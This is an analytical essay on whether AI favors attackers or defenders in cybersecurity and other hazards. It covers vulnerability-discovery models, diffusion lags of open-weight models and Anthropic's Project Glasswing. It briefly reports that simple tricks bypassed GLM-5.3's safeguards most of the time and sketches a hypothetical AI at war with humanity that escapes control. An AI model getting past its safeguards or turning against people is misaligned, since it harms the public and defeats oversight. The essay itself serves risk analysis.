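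One of these is a ground invasion. The defender does not know where the attacker will strike, so it spreads its troops evenly along the front. The attacker masses its troops at a few points, but only a limited number can usefully fight at each one. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's example, one unit is the largest force that can fight at a single point, the front has ten points, and the attacker must use up two soldiers to overcome each defender. If each side has one unit, the defender has a tenth of a unit at the point of attack, and 0.8 units break through. If each side has two units, 1.2 units break through. With four units each, 0.8 units break through. With five, none do, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can't use more than one unit at any of them.

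The Normandy landings of 1944 show the first half of this pattern. The Allies misled the German army about where they would land, so it had to spread its troops along the coast. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that if both armies had been much larger, the Germans could have defended all the likely beaches more comfortably.

Their other model concerns *zero-days*, software flaws that an attacker has found and the people responsible for the software have not. If a system contains N flaws and effort is measured in expected discoveries, the attacker can expect

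A × (N − D) ÷ N

zero-days, until one side has found everything. This is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed. At first the two sides mostly find different flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more zero-days. But the number of flaws is limited, and eventually the defender has found nearly all of them.

### A hundred flaws

The following example illustrates the pattern with invented numbers, not Garfinkel and Dafoe's. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Each side finds any given flaw with probability p, independently of the other, and defenders immediately fix everything they find. The attacker can use a flaw only if the attacker finds it and the defenders don't, so the average number of usable flaws is 100p(1 − p). The last column of the table shows what happens if defenders fix only half of what they find.

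| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | Usable flaws if they fix half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | about 1 | about 50 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, better tools for both sides make the program less safe until each side finds half the flaws, and safer after that. Evidence from the period when both sides improve from 10 to 50 percent would therefore suggest that AI favors attackers, while evidence from the later improvement to 90 percent would suggest that it favors defenders. In 2005 the security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that defenders gain little by searching for flaws, because attackers are unlikely to have found the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that this may be true when both sides find few flaws, but not when they find most of them.

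Even near the end of the curve, when each side finds 99 percent of the program's flaws, the chance that the attacker has at least one usable flaw is still about 63 percent. To get that chance below 10 percent, both sides have to find about 99.9 percent. The average of one usable flaw at 99 percent is a great improvement if each flaw leads to a stolen database, but it is far from good enough if a single flaw could cause an irrecoverable catastrophe.

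### When the assumptions fail

The eventual decline depends on four assumptions: the number of flaws is finite, attackers and defenders search equally well, defenders quickly fix the flaws they find, and few new flaws appear.

The table shows how much the outcome depends on repair. If defenders fix only half of what they find, the average number of usable flaws is 100p(1 − 0.5p), which rises to 50 and never falls. If they fix 90 percent, the number peaks at about 28 and then falls to 10. It falls only if defenders fix more than half of what they find. However good their search tools become, the attacker can still use the flaws they leave unrepaired.

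AI may make this problem worse before it makes it better, since finding flaws is easier to automate than the rest of the work. According to *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a study of the economics of finding and fixing bugs, the scarce resource is increasingly the time of software maintainers, who have to check each report, write a patch and release it. AI can rapidly increase the number of reports, especially for open-source software, without increasing the number of maintainers.

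Attackers and defenders may also have unequal abilities. If attackers find 90 percent of 100 flaws and defenders find only 10 percent, attackers are left with 81 usable flaws. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) discusses organizations in roughly this position, which are slow to adopt new technology and may face attackers who use AI while their own defenders do not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives one reason why the difference could last even if everyone can buy the same tools. Critical industries need reliable tools, but there are no standard ways to establish the quality of AI tools, and attackers do not need to wait for such standards. If instead defenders find 90 percent of the flaws and attackers find 10 percent, attackers are left with one usable flaw. Giving defenders early access to a new model is meant to create this kind of advantage.

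The example also assumes that the two sides' discoveries are independent, but AI may help defenders by making them overlap. If each side finds half the flaws, but defenders find 80 percent of the ones attackers find, the attackers have 10 usable flaws instead of 25. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that automated tools might produce this overlap, and there is now some evidence that they do. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* recounts that in May 2026 Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux operating system's core, complained of "enormous duplication" in security bug reports. Different people were finding the same bugs with the same AI tools, often on the same day.

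Those people were reporting bugs, not exploiting them, so the overlap between attackers and defenders may be smaller. Overlap also helps little if repairs are slow, because attackers can use a flaw that both sides have found until the patch is installed. Duplicate reports slow repairs further. Torvalds called the security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", and TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* notes that similar worries had already led some software projects to restrict or end their rewards for bug reports.

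### Finite and growing targets

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* observes that any fixed system has a finite number of vulnerabilities. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove that defenders will eventually close every weakness on a finite list, with probability 1, under three conditions: every open weakness has at least some minimum chance of discovery in each round of testing, every repair works, and later changes don't undo it. Their paper is about attacks on AI systems, but the theorem applies to weaknesses of any kind.

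The theorem also limits the time required. If there are N weaknesses and the minimum chance of finding each one is ε per round, the probability that any remain open after t rounds is at most N(1 − ε)^t. This limit depends much more on how hard the weaknesses are to find than on how many there are. With 100 weaknesses and a 10 percent chance per round, defenders can be 99 percent sure of closing them all within 88 rounds. With 10,000 weaknesses, they need 132. But with 100 weaknesses and a 1 percent chance per round, they need 917.

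A repair that closes a whole family of weaknesses saves even more time. If each round tests one of 100 weaknesses at random, closing them all one at a time takes 519 rounds on average. If the weaknesses fall into ten families of ten and each repair closes a family, it takes about 29. AI might help defenders make such repairs, for example by rewriting large bodies of old code to be more secure, a possibility that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions.

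Few systems stay the same, though. Majumdar and Chavan show that when a system keeps growing, defenders may eventually close each weakness without ever reaching a point when all of them are closed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* discusses the work of the policy researcher Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to give defenders more products to protect, and more complex ones, though it may also help them design products that are less vulnerable.

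When new flaws keep arriving, how fast defenders find and fix them matters more than the total number. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models flaws that appear at a steady rate, take time to discover, and then wait in a queue for repair. Each flaw attracts attackers, who attract more attackers. The average number of attacks per flaw is finite only if attackers multiply more slowly than defenders discover flaws, and also more slowly than defenders work through the queue. Otherwise the average has no upper limit, because a few flaws stay open so long that they attract enormous numbers of attacks, though most still suffer a limited number.

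Cosandal and colleagues use this to show that equal improvement on both sides can leave defenders worse off. In their starting case, the attackers' growth rate is 0.15, the defenders' discovery rate is 0.25, and the rate at which defenders work through the queue, after allowing for new arrivals, is 0.20. Each flaw is attacked 34 times on average. When AI doubles the capabilities of both sides, the queue rate rises to 1.20, but the discovery rate only doubles, to 0.50, while the attackers' growth rate rises to 0.55. Because the attackers' growth rate now exceeds the discovery rate, the average number of attacks per flaw is unlimited.

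This result depends on what AI speeds up. The attackers' growth rate more than triples because Cosandal and colleagues double the rate at which attackers arrive but not the rate at which they strike and move on. If AI doubled the strike rate too, their formula would give fewer than seven attacks per flaw. If it also doubled the rate at which new flaws appear, everything would happen twice as fast and the average would still be 34. They also consider attackers who lose interest in a flaw over time, and the average then never becomes unlimited. The model therefore shows that AI could overwhelm defenders even when both sides have equally good AI, but it does not establish that this will happen.

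### Hazards with no affordable defense

Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions that are enough for a conflict to favor offense at first and defense eventually. They do not claim that every conflict eventually favors defense. There must at first be gaps that the attacker can exploit, and the defender must eventually have the resources to cover every point of attack fully. Full coverage of a point must be enough to stop an attack there, and an attack that fails at every point must fail as a whole.

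Missile defense probably does not meet these conditions. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of success, then on average two out of ten missiles get through, and twenty out of a hundred. To stop them all, the ship would need almost a solid wall of interceptors, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt this is possible because the interceptors would get in each other's way. More missiles on both sides would then always favor the attacker. They think defense against drone swarms might be different, since defending drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, but they are far from certain.

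Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers a more extreme possibility, in which nuclear bombs had turned out to require only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Hundreds of people might then each destroy a city out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. Governments could not remove glass and metal from the world or make everyone forget the method.

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world changes in fundamental ways. Devastation here means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade. The world now has little ability to stop every individual who plans an atrocity and no reliable way to make governments cooperate, and a few people would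 destroy civilization even if it greatly harmed them. This vulnerability ends if protection becomes affordable. If no protective technology is possible and people keep the ability to cause the harm, the world is permanently vulnerable, and premise 1 is false for that hazard.

Bostrom thinks such a world might survive if governments watched everyone closely enough to stop any attack before it happened, or built institutions strong enough to prevent conflict between states. His most vivid example is a device that everyone wears around the neck, with cameras and microphones that AI monitors continuously. This could count as a remedy, and more capable AI would help supply it. But many people would not call the result safe, since a government could use the same system to hold power forever. In bad cases there would also be only hours or days to respond, so the system might have to exist before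 the hazard did, and later AI would come too late to build it.

Other inventions might do their damage the first time anyone used them, leaving no time to find a remedy. Before the first nuclear test, scientists calculated whether the explosion could set fire to the atmosphere, and correctly concluded that it could not. In 1954, another nuclear test released the energy of fifteen million tons of TNT instead of the expected six million or so, because scientists had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Bostrom considers it lucky that the mistake was in the second calculation and not the first.

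He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The hypothesis therefore doesn't prove that AI will create a hazard without a remedy. But anyone who claims as a general rule that defense wins in the end must rule out every such hazard. Neither Garfinkel and Dafoe's models nor Majumdar and Chavan's theorem can do that, because both assume that defense works at each point. Whether it does is a separate question for each technology, and some biological hazards have no known remedy yet.

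### Has the balance ever changed much?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, Tabarrok (2023) argues from history that the balance between attack and defense is usually stable. The cost of computing has fallen by a factor of about ten million since the 1970s, yet hackers have neither disappeared nor taken over the internet. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen by a factor of about a million, with no noticeable change in biological attacks. The share of the world's population that dies in war each year varies greatly, but it shows almost no long-run trend from 1400 to 2013, even though weapons changed from swords to nuclear bombs over that period. Tabarrok suggests that the balance is stable because every attacker is also a defender. An invader must hold the land it takes, and a hacker needs good security. He concludes that the burden of proof is on people who expect AI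 to upset the balance.

Cullen (2024), in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, replies that deaths in conflict do not measure the balance. The balance describes how easily one side can take something from another, and wars can be very deadly when defense is strong, as in the First World War. Other research also suggests that the damage does not follow the balance in any simple way. In the model in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, states are best off when defense has a large advantage and worst off when offense has a moderate one. In that case they pay for large armies to deter attacks, and the wars that do happen are long and destructive. When offense has a large advantage, wars are likely but shorter. James Fearon argues in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) that the historical record suggests the reverse of the usual view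 that war is more common when offense has the advantage.

Cullen also argues that a temporary advantage can be enough, because a conquered people gains nothing when its conqueror later has to defend itself. In the hundred-flaw example, attackers have nine usable flaws when each side finds 10 percent, 25 when each finds 50 percent, and nine again when each finds 90 percent. Comparing only the beginning with the end would miss the temporary increase.

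An AI at war with humanity also might not have to defend itself against its own weapons. Cullen's example is an AI that makes the air unbreathable, which would kill most people without doing much harm to the machines. This removes Tabarrok's reason for expecting stability, though only for an AI that no longer needs people to maintain it.

Cullen's last point is weaker. The worst wars have killed a growing share of the world's population, which might suggest that weapons are outpacing defenses, but a commenter pointed out that wars have also come to involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War of the 1640s killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the British population but only a tiny share of the world's, while the world wars drew in much of the planet.

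Most of these criticisms don't apply to Tabarrok's evidence from cybersecurity, because it concerns attacks rather than deaths in war. It is a good reason to doubt that more computing power alone will make hackers unstoppable, but it doesn't support the expectation that AI will make software secure for good. If the balance between attack and defense stays about the same, the end result will be much like the present, and attackers will still sometimes succeed despite defenders' constant work.

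### What makes a safe endpoint likely

A safe endpoint is most likely when there are a limited number of weaknesses and each can be fixed permanently. If defenders can only monitor weaknesses, finding more of them helps attackers, because defenders have limited attention and attackers need only one unguarded point. For example, a bank can fill a hole in its vault with concrete, but if it finds another way for thieves to trick its staff, it has to keep training the staff.

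Defense also does better when one repair fixes many weaknesses, can be tested before people rely on it, and costs little to copy. Protection must stay cheap compared with attack. If stopping each attack costs a thousand times as much as launching it, a richer defender can hold out for a while, but growth on both sides won't make the defender safe.

How much failure people can tolerate may matter more than any of this. A society can live with a defense that stops 99 percent of credit card fraud, but one that stops 99 percent of attempts to destroy civilization will probably fail if there are a few hundred attempts. To end up safe from that kind of hazard, defenders must remove nearly every opportunity for attack or ensure that almost nobody has both the means and the desire to try.

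People can change some of these properties, but no policy can make a physically impossible defense possible. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the balance in cybersecurity is likely to depend partly on who gets access to AI models, what research receives funding, and what standards developers must meet before releasing products. Those choices affect how fast new weaknesses appear as well as how fast defenders find old ones. A company with excellent tools for finding flaws can still end up with more flaws each year if it uses AI to write code faster than anyone can check it.

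## What determines how long the gap lasts

Even if defense wins in the end, attackers can do harm until the remedy is in place. The length of that period depends on two dates:

gap = date when most people who need the remedy have it − date when would-be attackers can use the hazard

If the result is negative, the remedy came first and the gap is zero.

Before a remedy can protect anyone, someone has to find it, build it, get permission to use it and deploy it. For the danger to arrive, a leading laboratory has to reach the dangerous capability, which then has to spread to people who would misuse it. If work on the remedy starts on the day of the laboratory's breakthrough, the gap is the time the remedy takes minus the time the capability takes to spread.

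Suppose a remedy takes six months to find, six to build and 24 to deploy, and nobody has to approve it. The remedy is in place after 36 months. If the hazard spreads in 12 months, the gap is 24 months. The table shows how the gap changes when AI speeds up some of the steps. All times are in months.

| | Finding | Building | Deployment | Diffusion | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 6 | 24 | 12 | 24 |
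| Research ten times as fast, diffusion in one month | 0.6 | 0.6 | 24 | 1 | 24.2 |
| Deployment also one and a half times as fast, diffusion in four months | 0.6 | 0.6 | 16 | 4 | 13.2 |

In the second case, AI makes finding and building ten times faster, yet the gap is slightly longer than before. The faster research saves 10.8 months, but attackers get the hazard 11 months sooner. Even if finding and building took no time, the gap would still be 23 months. The gap shrinks substantially only in the third case, where faster deployment saves eight months and slower diffusion saves three.

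The slowest step in the remedy therefore mostly determines how long the gap lasts. Speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took, a limit known in computing as Amdahl's law.

The end date also depends on how many systems need the remedy. If half of the remaining unprotected systems get it every six months, 90 percent have it after about 20 months, but 99 percent have it only after about 40. If the last few percent of systems are enough to cause a disaster, the gap therefore lasts about 20 months longer.

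### The steps that AI speeds up least

AI can greatly speed up finding and building a remedy, because both are mostly research. But the later steps depend on factories, human bodies, laws and other people's cooperation.

A factory can make only so many doses or transformers a month, and a company that wants more may have to build another factory. A trial of whether a treatment still works after a year takes at least a year, however quickly AI designed the treatment. AI might pick better candidates, so fewer trials fail, but the successful trial still has to run.

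The need for legal approval can delay software too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that an AI system defending a sensitive network might need direct access to it and permission to act without waiting for a person. That would create new risks, so regulators have good reason not to approve such systems quickly.

Old equipment may be the hardest to fix. SecureWorld's *Alert* quotes a warning that cheap AI hacking tools will do the most damage to old networked devices such as cameras, door controls and heating systems, because owners often don't know what they have and rarely patch it. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic of releasing dangerous models says a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Even automatic browser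 updates take time to reach users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, describe how a freely available model used that delay to attack Firefox for about $1,000 in computing.

Much of the world's software also depends on volunteers, who are already struggling with the AI-assisted bug reports described earlier. AI could check the reports for them, but only if they trust it enough to stop checking everything themselves.

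Agreement between governments can take longer still. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the UK's AI Safety Institute had not received leading models to test before their release, and that one reason people gave was the difficulty of coordinating with similar institutes elsewhere. Rival powers face a harder problem, since each wants proof that the other is keeping its promises.

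None of these times is completely fixed. Sometimes a remedy avoids the slow step. A hospital that can't replace an old scanner for ten years, for example, might put a filter on its network this month. AI agents could also do much of the tedious work of installing updates, if organizations let them. But someone who expects AI to shorten the gap has to say which slow step it will shorten or avoid, because faster discovery alone doesn't speed up the other steps.

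### Adaptation buffers

Slow diffusion gives defenders a head start. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls this an *adaptation buffer*, the limited period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but attackers can't do it yet. If the whole remedy is in place before the buffer ends, there is no gap.

Toner argued against proposals to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely. Her objection depends on distinguishing two kinds of policy target. A *frontier target* is whatever system is most advanced at the time, which needs an enormous computing cluster that governments can find and regulate. A *fixed-capability target* is a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack the power grid. The first model with that ability may be extremely expensive, but later ones get cheaper every year, so a government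 has to watch more and more people to control who has the ability.

She compares this to a world in which nuclear weapons need less and less uranium. At first inspectors could watch the mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In reality, the need for enriched uranium has made nuclear nonproliferation at least somewhat enforceable. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, enforcement has still taken treaties, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

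Toner still supports limited delays, such as keeping the newest models private for a while, because they lengthen the buffer. The other way to lengthen it is to predict dangerous capabilities sooner. If people foresaw the hazard six months before the breakthrough and started work immediately, the gap in the third case above would fall from 13.2 months to 7.2. But Pilz and colleagues warn that developers may not notice a dangerous ability in their own model until many people are using it, by which time part of the buffer is gone and no one has started on a remedy.

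Some hazards have no buffer. Toner mentions that someone could discover a technique that makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also says her argument doesn't cover AI systems that escape human control. Such a system would be dangerous even if it never left the laboratory that built it.

### How cheaper computing spreads capabilities

Pilz and colleagues explain why capabilities get cheaper and why the leaders can stay ahead anyway. They treat a model's performance as a function of the money its developer spends on computing for training:

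performance = f(spending)

The function improves over time because chips do more calculations per dollar and better algorithms need fewer calculations for the same result. Calculations per dollar double about every two years, and in image recognition, the number of calculations needed halved about every nine months. If both trends continue, the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 3.6 a year. That fits one of the paper's examples fairly well. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

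The same improvement has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more, so the developers who spend the most get better models than before. A small company can eventually train a model that only a large developer could have trained a few years earlier, but by then the large developer has a better one. Large developers therefore usually encounter new dangers first. They may also be able to use their stronger models to find and fix weaknesses before weaker models can be used to exploit them.

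That advantage shrinks if a task has a performance ceiling, because the leaders get close to it and everyone else catches up. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement hardly matters. Leaders could still run more copies of their models than anyone else, which would help them search software for flaws. Extra copies might help much less in biology, where Pilz and colleagues think even a very capable model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model had designed.

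If the cost of training falls by a factor of 3.6 a year, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $1 million after a little more than three and a half years. In practice, models spread much faster because most people don't have to train their own. Once a company with a large budget trains a model and publishes its weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download it and the company can't take it back. The length of the buffer therefore depends heavily on what a handful of companies decide to release.

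### How far open models trail the leaders

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones is a reasonable first estimate of diffusion time. Epoch AI put this lag at four months on average for January to late May 2026, using an index that combines many tests. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. When it required the open model to score higher, the lag grew to six months. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

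*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives more recent figures. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. But Kimi had been only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. The lag grows by a day every day between releases, so an estimate depends partly on its date. The lag at release matters more for the gap, since that is when attackers can first download the model.

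These figures may be too short. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder to raise scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found a lag of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Laboratories may also have stronger unreleased models, but this gives defenders more time only if the laboratories warn them or let them use those models.

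For a particular hazard, the lag in the relevant skill is a better guide. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that leading open-weight models trailed the frontier by four to seven months in cybersecurity, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The shorter figure came from 70 separate hacking tasks, and the longer one from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence because it used fewer of them.

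AISI also found that the open models were cheaper. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that performed about as well as the older Claude model. Even when anyone can download a dangerous model, it may still be too expensive for some people to use, but falling prices remove that protection too.

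AISI did not know whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had shown in April. Within weeks, in August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai considered its next model, GLM-5.3, capable enough to hold back the weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) then tested the model at Anthropic and found that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could, and that simple tricks got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time.

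Anthropic sells a competing product, but other measurements broadly agree about GLM-5.3's ability. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give it a score of 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview. The capability therefore took about five months to spread, or slightly longer if only a full match counts. Stamos had guessed about six months. Defenders used the time to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues, though finding a vulnerability is only the first step toward fixing it.

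The same index shows the access and performance effects together. By October, anyone could download models roughly as capable as those the leaders had offered in the spring, but the best closed models had reached 171 on the index. Barry gives the lag at that point in the title of *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

If diffusion takes five months, the gap is zero only if all the steps of a remedy fit into those five months. In the third case above, research takes 1.2 months, so deployment would have to take 3.8 months instead of 16.

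The buffer also depends on the attacker, and it is shortest against the most capable ones. A government may train its own model or steal one before any open version exists. Someone with only a home computer may have to wait longer, though not by much. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models able to run on consumer graphics cards match the performance of the leading models within a year.

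### Adapting to a capability that has spread

Once a capability has spread, people can still change how much harm it does. Bernardi and colleagues call this *societal adaptation*, which means reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. They compare it to building sea walls, rather than cutting emissions, in response to climate change.

Bernardi and colleagues divide adaptation by where it interrupts the harm. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing secrets. The company can make the attempt harder by hiding its employees' contact details, which is *avoidance*. It can train employees to recognize the emails, which is *defense*. It can also put false documents among the real ones, so that a successful thief learns less. They call this *remedy*, but elsewhere in this report the word has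 a broader meaning that could include all three.

The gap can close before the best remedy is ready. A city might need ten years to replace the control systems of its power grid, but it could give hospitals backup power and practice restarting the grid within one. If those measures make an attack tolerable, the gap closes once they are in place. The length of the gap therefore depends on the slowest step in the quickest remedy that is good enough. Limiting the damage in this way works much better for a blackout than for a catastrophe that nobody could recover from.

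Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, put it into practice, measure whether it works, and begin again with whatever risk remains. They call a society that can do this well *resilient*. Their examples suggest that acting may be harder than knowing what to do. Societies took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood its effects. Governments, companies and the public have to agree on the problem, and some institution needs the money, skill and authority to respond.

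Starting early can help. The American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H paid for work to protect infrastructure before AI became very good at finding software flaws. But most of what slows adaptation happens during deployment, and better AI research does little to speed up slow institutions.

### When gaps overlap

The example so far has one hazard and one remedy, but AI keeps improving. Suppose a new hazard reaches attackers every 18 months. If each gap lasts 13.2 months, people get almost five months of safety before the next one opens. If each lasts 24.2 months, the next gap opens before the previous one closes, so at least one is always open.

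The average number of open gaps is the length of each gap divided by the time between hazards. Faster AI can increase this number even if it doesn't make any single gap longer. If AI research goes ten times as fast, so that hazards arrive every 1.8 months, but deployment still takes 24 months, about 13 gaps are open at once.

That assumes people can work on all the remedies at the same time. If one agency has to deploy them one by one, each takes 16 months, and a new hazard arrives every 12 months, the second remedy waits four months, the third waits eight, and the tenth waits three years. Bernardi and colleagues worry that AI could raise challenges faster than society can respond, and that harm left alone may become much harder to reverse. If many people lost their jobs, for instance, the resulting unrest could be harder to deal with than the first stages of automation would have been, so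 one gap could make the next one longer.

Toner is also pessimistic about what would happen if several new kinds of misuse came within a few years, along with economic disruption, international turmoil and the possibility of losing control of AI. "I don't particularly like our chances," she writes.

When gaps overlap indefinitely, there is no single transition to get through. That may be tolerable if the damage is repairable, but not if each gap carries some chance of an irrecoverable catastrophe. If that chance is 2 percent per gap, the chance of surviving them all falls below half after 35 gaps. That takes about 52 years if hazards arrive every 18 months, and a little over five if they arrive every 1.8 months.

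Cybersecurity may already have overlapping gaps. The best closed models improved from 165 to 171 on Epoch AI's index before any open model had reached 165, and Anthropic said in April that defending the world's infrastructure might take years. But a higher score means a new hazard only if Mowshowitz is right that each generation of models can find deeper flaws than the last.

The overlap could end if each remedy addressed a whole class of hazards, if deployment became much faster, or if further progress in AI stopped creating new ways to do harm. Progress showed no sign of slowing in late 2026. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record on Epoch AI's general index, scoring above the earlier trend.

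## Cybersecurity: software flaws and broken encryption

Cybersecurity offers the best evidence on premise 2, that people deploy the remedy soon enough. Since April 2026, AI has found software flaws much faster than people have fixed them. A replacement for the weakened encryption methods already exists, but installing it does not protect messages that someone has already copied.

### From flaw to fix

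A security flaw is a mistake that lets an outsider make a program do something its makers never intended, such as reveal a list of passwords. To fix one, someone first has to find it, and someone then reproduces it to confirm that it is real and judge how serious it is. They report it privately to the program's maintainers, who write and release a correction, called a patch. Everyone who runs the program then has to install the patch, and they are no safer until they do.

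An attacker has less to do than a defender. After finding a flaw, the attacker writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to steal data or take over a machine. This can be difficult because many flaws only crash a program, and modern systems often force attackers to combine several flaws. But the attacker doesn't need a volunteer's attention or a customer's permission, or have to wait for millions of people to restart their computers. AI can therefore speed up nearly everything the attacker does.

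Releasing a patch also helps attackers, because they can see which part of the program was flawed. The $1,000 attack on Firefox described earlier took advantage of this. As Anthropic explains, the industry customarily keeps a new flaw secret for 90 days after its discovery or, if a patch comes out sooner, for about 45 days after the patch. The delay gives users time to update, but it works only if nobody else finds the flaw or studies the patch in the meantime, and AI makes both more likely.

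### The fuzzer precedent

When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview, it pointed to the fuzzer as a precedent. A fuzzer feeds a program enormous numbers of random or slightly damaged inputs and records which ones make it crash. The computer scientist Barton Miller named the technique in 1988, after noise on a telephone line kept crashing the programs he was using from home. Security specialists later worried that large-scale fuzzing would help attackers find flaws faster. It did, but defenders adopted it too, and since 2016 Google has run a free service that continuously fuzzes important open-source programs. Anthropic expects AI models to become a defender's tool in the same way.

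The fuzzing precedent is encouraging about the long-run outcome, but fuzzers made less work for people during the transition than AI does. A fuzzer supplies the exact input that crashes the program, so a maintainer can confirm the problem by running the program on that input. AI finds subtler flaws, including some that never cause a crash, and people may have to argue about whether the behavior is dangerous. Maintainers also often run fuzzers on their own code, whereas someone with an AI model can search a thousand projects and send the results to people who never asked for them.

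### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program to give defenders a head start, began in April 2026 with about 50 organizations that build or maintain software that much of the internet depends on. They used Mythos Preview to search their own code for flaws. Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read and reuse the code of such projects, and volunteers often maintain it.

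Anthropic reported that by May 22 the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

The open-source search gives a clearer view of each step, because Anthropic published how many flaws had reached it.

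| Serious flaws in open-source projects, by May 22, 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Those that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Those that proved real | 1,587 |
| Those that proved both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

Six independent security firms did most of the checking. They found that 90.6 percent of the flaws checked were real, but only 62.4 percent were as serious as the model had estimated. If the same share holds for the unchecked flaws, the model had already found almost 3,900 serious ones.

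People had checked only 28 percent of what the model found, and maintainers had patched only 14 percent of what Anthropic reported. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. It had sent some of its 530 reports unchecked because maintainers asked to see the findings directly.

One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a library of encryption code with a good reputation for security. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificate that proves a website's identity, and so run a fake bank site that looked genuine. The maintainers have patched it. But billions of devices use wolfSSL, and the patch protects a device only after the manufacturer includes it in an update and the owner installs the update.

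### Paid staff and volunteers

Organizations that fix their own code did much better. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. Anthropic also sells a tool that lets companies search their own code for vulnerabilities with a weaker, publicly available model. Customers used it to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities within three weeks of its launch.

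That figure covers flaws of every severity, so it is not directly comparable with the 75 serious ones that open-source maintainers had patched. Still, a weaker model led to many more repairs. The company that finds the flaw can assign an employee to fix it, without having to write a careful report to a stranger who may not answer. If it runs the program on its own servers, it can also install the patch.

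Some open-source maintainers, already overloaded, asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly so they had time to design the patches. Anthropic says a serious bug takes two weeks to patch on average. If that average covers only bugs already patched, the true average is longer, because the slowest repairs were still unfinished.

Daniel Stenberg's experience shows how much of this work can be wasted. Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer program included in many devices. Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl. According to Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug with no effect on security, and one was a real vulnerability.

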